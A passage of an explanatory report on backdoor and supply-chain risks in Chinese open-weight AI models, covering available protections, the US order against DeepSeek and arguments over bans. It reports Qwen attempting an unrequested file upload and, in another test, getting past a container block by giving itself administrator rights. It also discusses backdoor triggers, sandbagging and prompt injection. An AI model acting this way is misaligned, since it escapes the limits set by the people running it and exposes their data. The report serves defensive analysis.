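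Constantin reports that in a separate offline test, Qwen tried to create a disk in the computer's memory without the necessary rights. When the container blocked this, Qwen got around the restriction by giving itself administrator rights. This is a good reason to restrict such an agent, but it suggests a general tendency to bypass obstacles rather than loyalty to the Chinese government.

Cohere has an obvious interest in the matter because it sells its own models to governments as "sovereign AI" and competes directly with free models such as Qwen. Bot Mutiny notes that Cohere's post promotes its own models and that the test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of the security company AISLE. But Cohere also reported how rare the behaviour was, disclosed that the second run was normal and published traces that its critics could use.

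Alibaba could help settle the question by saying whether its practice tasks upload files to its cloud. Reuters could not reach the company on the day of Cohere's announcement because it was outside Alibaba's business hours, and Alibaba does not appear to have explained the behaviour publicly since.

Wes recommends separating four claims: that the model began an unrequested action, that it chose a particular destination, that data got out, and that someone intended this. The first is well supported. The replays are evidence against a fixed destination, the sandbox prevented any transfer, and nobody has established intent. The first claim alone is enough reason for a company to deny the model an open internet connection. Wes would also not give the model broad authority to act until someone has investigated further.

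### The search for a state's hand

Semafor wrote in July 2026 that the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence". It was referring to backdoors that would send out users' information. The Qwen upload seemed at first to be one, but IBTimes UK reports that independent reviewers found no evidence of a deliberate backdoor, so the incident does not overturn Semafor's judgement. Nor do the malicious files on model hubs, because the people who found them did not attribute them to any government and the harm did not come from behaviour the models had learned.

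Governments have attacked software supply chains. In 2020 hackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In April 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Security companies have also repeatedly traced malicious packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript code, to North Korean hackers. Model hubs offer similar opportunities, so intelligence agencies have probably considered them.

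Investigators in such cases usually rely on traces such as servers the same group has used before, reused code, or the movement of stolen money. A malicious model file can leave such traces. The South Korean address in JFrog's example was a weak lead, because attackers often work through other people's machines. A backdoor that only makes a model write worse code, however, contacts no server and contains no program code of its own to compare.

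Proving that someone planted a backdoor may not reveal who did it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool widely used on Linux systems. A contributor called Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before adding the backdoor. The patience and skill this took made many experts suspect a government. Investigators had the malicious code, the messages and a dated record of every change, but they still have not publicly established who Jia Tan was. People who study open-weight models rarely have a comparable record of how a model came to behave as it does.

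The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only modest evidence that no state has planted one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a government has put a backdoor into a popular open model, and a one-in-five chance that outsiders would have found and reported it by now. The absence of such a report should lower the estimate to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

The absence of reports would be stronger evidence against a backdoor if detection were better. If outsiders had a 90% chance of finding the backdoor, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%.

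## Which protections and restrictions fit which threat

A company can guard against many of these threats without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. The most dependable measures limit what the model can access and check what it produces, and they make sense whichever country the model comes from. Governments have relied more on bans. A ban can address a risk that nobody can detect, but it is hard to enforce once people have renamed and retrained a model.

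| Protection | What it guards against | Main cost | Does it work if nobody finds the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking open network access | Agents that send data out | Agents lose web search and easy downloads | Yes, against most leaks but not sabotage |
| Limiting permissions | Backdoored or hijacked agents | More set-up, and waiting for approvals | Yes, it limits the damage |
| Reviewing and scanning all code | Security holes | Staff time | Often |
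| Hiding the customer's identity from the model | Insecure code for chosen users | Some loss of useful context | Yes, if the trigger is a detail the company removes |
| Checking file fingerprints and formats | Malicious files and tampered copies | Very little | Only if the lab's original is clean |
| Testing with real context | Triggers in the company's own work | Hundreds of runs | No, the test has to set it off |
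| Retraining | Backdoors, deliberate weakness, political slant | Computing time and good examples | Sometimes |
| Keeping a second model ready | Dependence on one supplier | Testing everything twice | No, but it speeds up a switch once someone does |

### Limiting what a model can do

DoorDash told the House committees that it treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. Uren finds this reassuring. Most of these measures would help even against an undiscovered backdoor, but the description is DoorDash's own, given to the committees investigating it.

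Direct evidence supports blocking network access, since Cohere's sandbox stopped Qwen's attempted upload. Instead of cutting an agent off completely, a company can send every request through a gateway that allows only a short list of addresses, such as its own code store. It also has to block the internal address from which cloud machines collect access keys. Allowing public sites can leave a gap, because an agent with permission to post on a code-sharing site can post secrets there. Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from quietly damaging the files it is working on.

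Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do. The programmer Simon Willison warns against giving one agent private data, text written by strangers and a way to send messages out, because a stranger could hide instructions in the text that make the agent send them the data. A backdoored model could leak data even without text from strangers, since the trigger may already be in the company's own files. One solution is to split up the work, so that an agent reads a support ticket and drafts the reply, while an ordinary program sends it only to the customer's address on file. People can approve the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. But if an agent takes 50,000 actions a day, reviewing even 1% of them means 500 decisions, and tired reviewers stop reading what they approve.

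Neither measure makes generated code safer, because the harm occurs when the code later runs in a product. Companies therefore have to review code whatever model wrote it. American tools also write plenty of flawed code, so review is worthwhile even if no lab has planted anything. In the staff-directory example, a rule rejecting any database command that contains a visitor's raw text would catch the flaw, even if nobody knew that the agency's name had triggered it.

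Rules that require scanning and human review of code work best on familiar mistakes. If a scanner and a human reviewer each caught 70% of flaws independently, 9% would get past both. A lab that chose flaws the scanner misses would raise that to 30%. Using another developer's model as an extra reviewer should help, since a lab that trained its model to plant a flaw could also train it to overlook that flaw.

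A company can also withhold the trigger from the model. A script can replace the agency's name in the licence header with a placeholder before sending the code, then restore it afterwards. This is easy to do and would defeat the header attack even if nobody had detected it. But names also appear in web addresses, folder names and comments, so a simple script will miss some. It also cannot help if the trigger is a date or a broad subject.

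### Checks that catch only some backdoors

Hash checks and safe file formats take little effort and reliably protect against tampered copies and malicious files, but they don't protect against the lab itself. A volunteer's compressed copy is harder to check because the lab has published no hash for it. A company can avoid this by downloading the original and compressing it itself, using the lab's chat template.

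A company testing for triggers has an advantage over CrowdStrike and Booz Allen because it knows what inputs its model will receive in use. It can run the same tasks many times with and without its real system prompt, file headers and customer names. It can also set the date forward to look for a trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. A clean result applies only to the contexts tested, so the company has to repeat the test when it takes on a new client or lets the agent read a new source.

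Retraining can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but the company cannot tell whether it has worked. In the experiments on Qwen coding models, retraining was much less effective when the attacker had prepared for it. Results from the British sandbagging exercise suggest that the company should train the model on the tasks where a hidden weakness would matter most.

Of these measures, only retraining does much about political slant. A news service has to test its model's answers in every language it uses, or choose another model for sensitive subjects.

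### The US order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order dates from 24 July and rests on a 2018 law about supply-chain risk. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, except in work for the government.

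Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service, which collects personal information and stores data in China. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. Only one reason clearly applies to downloaded weights, a warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". DHS supports this warning by citing flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights.

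The order applies more widely than its reasons do. It covers all information technology products that DeepSeek developed, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order identifies the company's free open-source models as a threat. An agency that runs the weights on its own server therefore almost certainly has to remove them. The Czech cybersecurity agency, by contrast, exempted local copies that cannot contact DeepSeek.

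The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by The Register, says it is unclear whether this means software that calls a DeepSeek model or any software containing code that DeepSeek wrote. It is also unclear whether agencies may use services such as OpenRouter, whose customers may not know which model answered a request.

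| Product | Does a civilian agency have to remove it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or API | Yes |
| DeepSeek weights on the agency's own server | Almost certainly |
| A vendor's product built on fine-tuned DeepSeek weights | Almost certainly |
| Another company's model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear |
| Software containing code that DeepSeek wrote | Unclear |
| Qwen, Kimi or GLM | No |

Contractors must interpret these words quickly. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that many must check whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek-based products or used them in contract work, and report anything they find within three business days. They can ask their programmers and suppliers, but they can't reliably tell from the code itself which model wrote it. Gabrielle Hempel of the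 security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, says the challenge is to make such rules "sufficiently clear and technically enforceable".

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended around 22 September, four weeks before publication, so vendors who first heard of the order in October were too late to ask an agency to request one. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it would presumably need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models. Congress had already barred DeepSeek from intelligence systems, and that law includes exceptions for research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

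Until agencies remove the products, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep better logs and flag unusual activity. These measures could reveal an agent that sends data out, but not a flaw that a model has already written into an agency's software.

The order probably causes little direct disruption. In June 2025 FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported that the Department of Agriculture had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January. That is weak evidence about the use of DeepSeek models inside vendors' products, which is harder to see. The order also doesn't stop the government from using other Chinese models, including those from Z.ai, which faces the most serious allegations of military ties.

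Other governments acted earlier, mostly over data collection. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists bans on official use in Belgium, Italy and Taiwan, and restrictions in Canada, India and the Netherlands. Taiwan's ban also covers critical infrastructure, and the House chairs now want similar protection for US critical infrastructure.

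### An AI bill of materials

The House report of November 2026 makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they include barring all Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and prohibiting the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them. Congress has not enacted any of the recommendations. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would block agencies from buying software that "relies on" Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That wording is clearer than the DHS order's, since software does not rely on a model that only helped write it.

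The chairs also want an AI bill of materials, which would help agencies enforce such rules. Ordinary software already has an equivalent, a list of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. After engineers found the Log4j flaw in 2021, a company with a complete list could look up which of its products were affected. For the hospital's help-desk product, an AI version might record:

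- the model's name, version and publisher;
- a hash of the exact weights file;
- the model it came from, and whether someone fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled it;
- the data used for fine-tuning;
- the chat template and any other code that came with it.

Two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for models, but filling them in correctly is harder. Compressing or fine-tuning a model creates a new file with a different hash, so a hash can identify an exact copy of a model but not the model it was made from. The hospital therefore depends on what each earlier developer wrote down, and fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face have a base model listed. If each of three links had an 80% chance of being recorded accurately, the whole chain would be accurate only about 51% of the time.

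Renaming a model can hide which model it was built from. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that its configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders can make that check only when a developer publishes the files, which Cursor has not done for Composer 2. An expert who has the weights can often identify a fine-tuned model's parent, because light fine-tuning changes most of the weights only slightly. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs and may share none of its weights, in which case comparing weights would not reveal the connection.

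A bill of materials shows who needs to replace a model once someone has found a backdoor in it, but it cannot detect the backdoor. The bill would probably be more accurate in federal contracts than on a model hub, because a supplier who lies to the government risks prosecution.

The chairs also propose an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents. Unlike Cohere, the board would have no commercial interest in what it found when examining a case like Qwen's attempted upload. But it could not force Alibaba to hand over training records.

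### Whether to ban models by country of origin

One argument for a ban is that the tests are weak. If a lab can train a backdoor to evade every known scanner, a government that waits for proof may not get it until an attack happens. The chairs also argue that acting early is cheaper, citing Huawei and the Chinese drone maker DJI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, police departments and infrastructure operators were already using DJI's drones widely when Washington restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

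Companies may also take more risk than is good for everyone else. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to lower their initial costs. A company that uses a cheap model keeps the savings, but its customers bear much of the harm if the model leaks their data.

A rough inequality shows when acting early would pay over five years:

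5 × c < p × (R + L)

Here c is the yearly cost of a ban, and p is the chance that someone discovers a serious problem within five years. R is the cost of removing the models at that point, and L is the harm they have done by then. With p = 5% and R = $5 billion, the cost of replacing Huawei's equipment, the expected saving on removal is $250 million, or $50 million a year. A general ban could easily cost more, since it would reach $50 million a year if it cost 5,000 companies $10,000 each. Removing models should also cost less than replacing Huawei's equipment, because it requires no work on cell towers.

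The case for a ban therefore depends mainly on L, which varies greatly with how the model is used. A sabotaged model could do great harm in a power grid's control software and very little in a program that sorts restaurant photos. This favours a ban on sensitive uses over a general ban. The chairs seemed to agree in July, when they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" in a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee published.

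Opponents of a ban point out that no backdoor has been proven. Yeni Safak notes that the House report did not establish that Chinese models had caused an attack or a leak at any of the three companies it examined. Opponents also argue that a ban would take away useful tools. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a July 2026 letter in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called losing access to such models a "tax on intelligence". In a survey mentioned in the letter, nearly half of the founders used open-weight models, though not necessarily Chinese ones.

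Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed a similar letter, sells the chips that run these models. American labs that sell closed models would gain customers from a ban. Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, writes that the labs' real complaint is distillation, and that citing national security is one way the government can get companies to stop using Chinese models.

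The Atlantic Council article recommends that regulators pursue harmful conduct instead of banning code. That works for theft or hacking with a visible victim, but a prosecutor cannot act on a backdoor that nobody has found. The article is more persuasive on the problem of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. A ban that covered modified models would forbid R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship, while one that exempted them would let anyone escape the ban with a little fine-tuning.

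Bans based on a model's country of origin also miss some threats. A hostile intelligence agency could tamper with a popular American model and upload the copy anonymously. Bans on using a model don't restrain attackers either. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule against banks using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker from using it.

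Other suppliers and governments can also exert pressure, as the US government did when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. For a company in Germany or India, banning Chinese models would reduce its dependence on China but increase its dependence on the United States.

Better domestic models would reduce dependence without forbidding anything. The House report proposes a national programme that offers American open-model developers public computing power, shared testing and federal customers. The programme would also let them legally train on the outputs of leading American models, which Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving labs antitrust protection to cooperate on security, provided they regularly release capable open-weight models.

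Competitive American models would also make any later ban less disruptive, because companies could switch to them. Those companies would still need network limits and code review.
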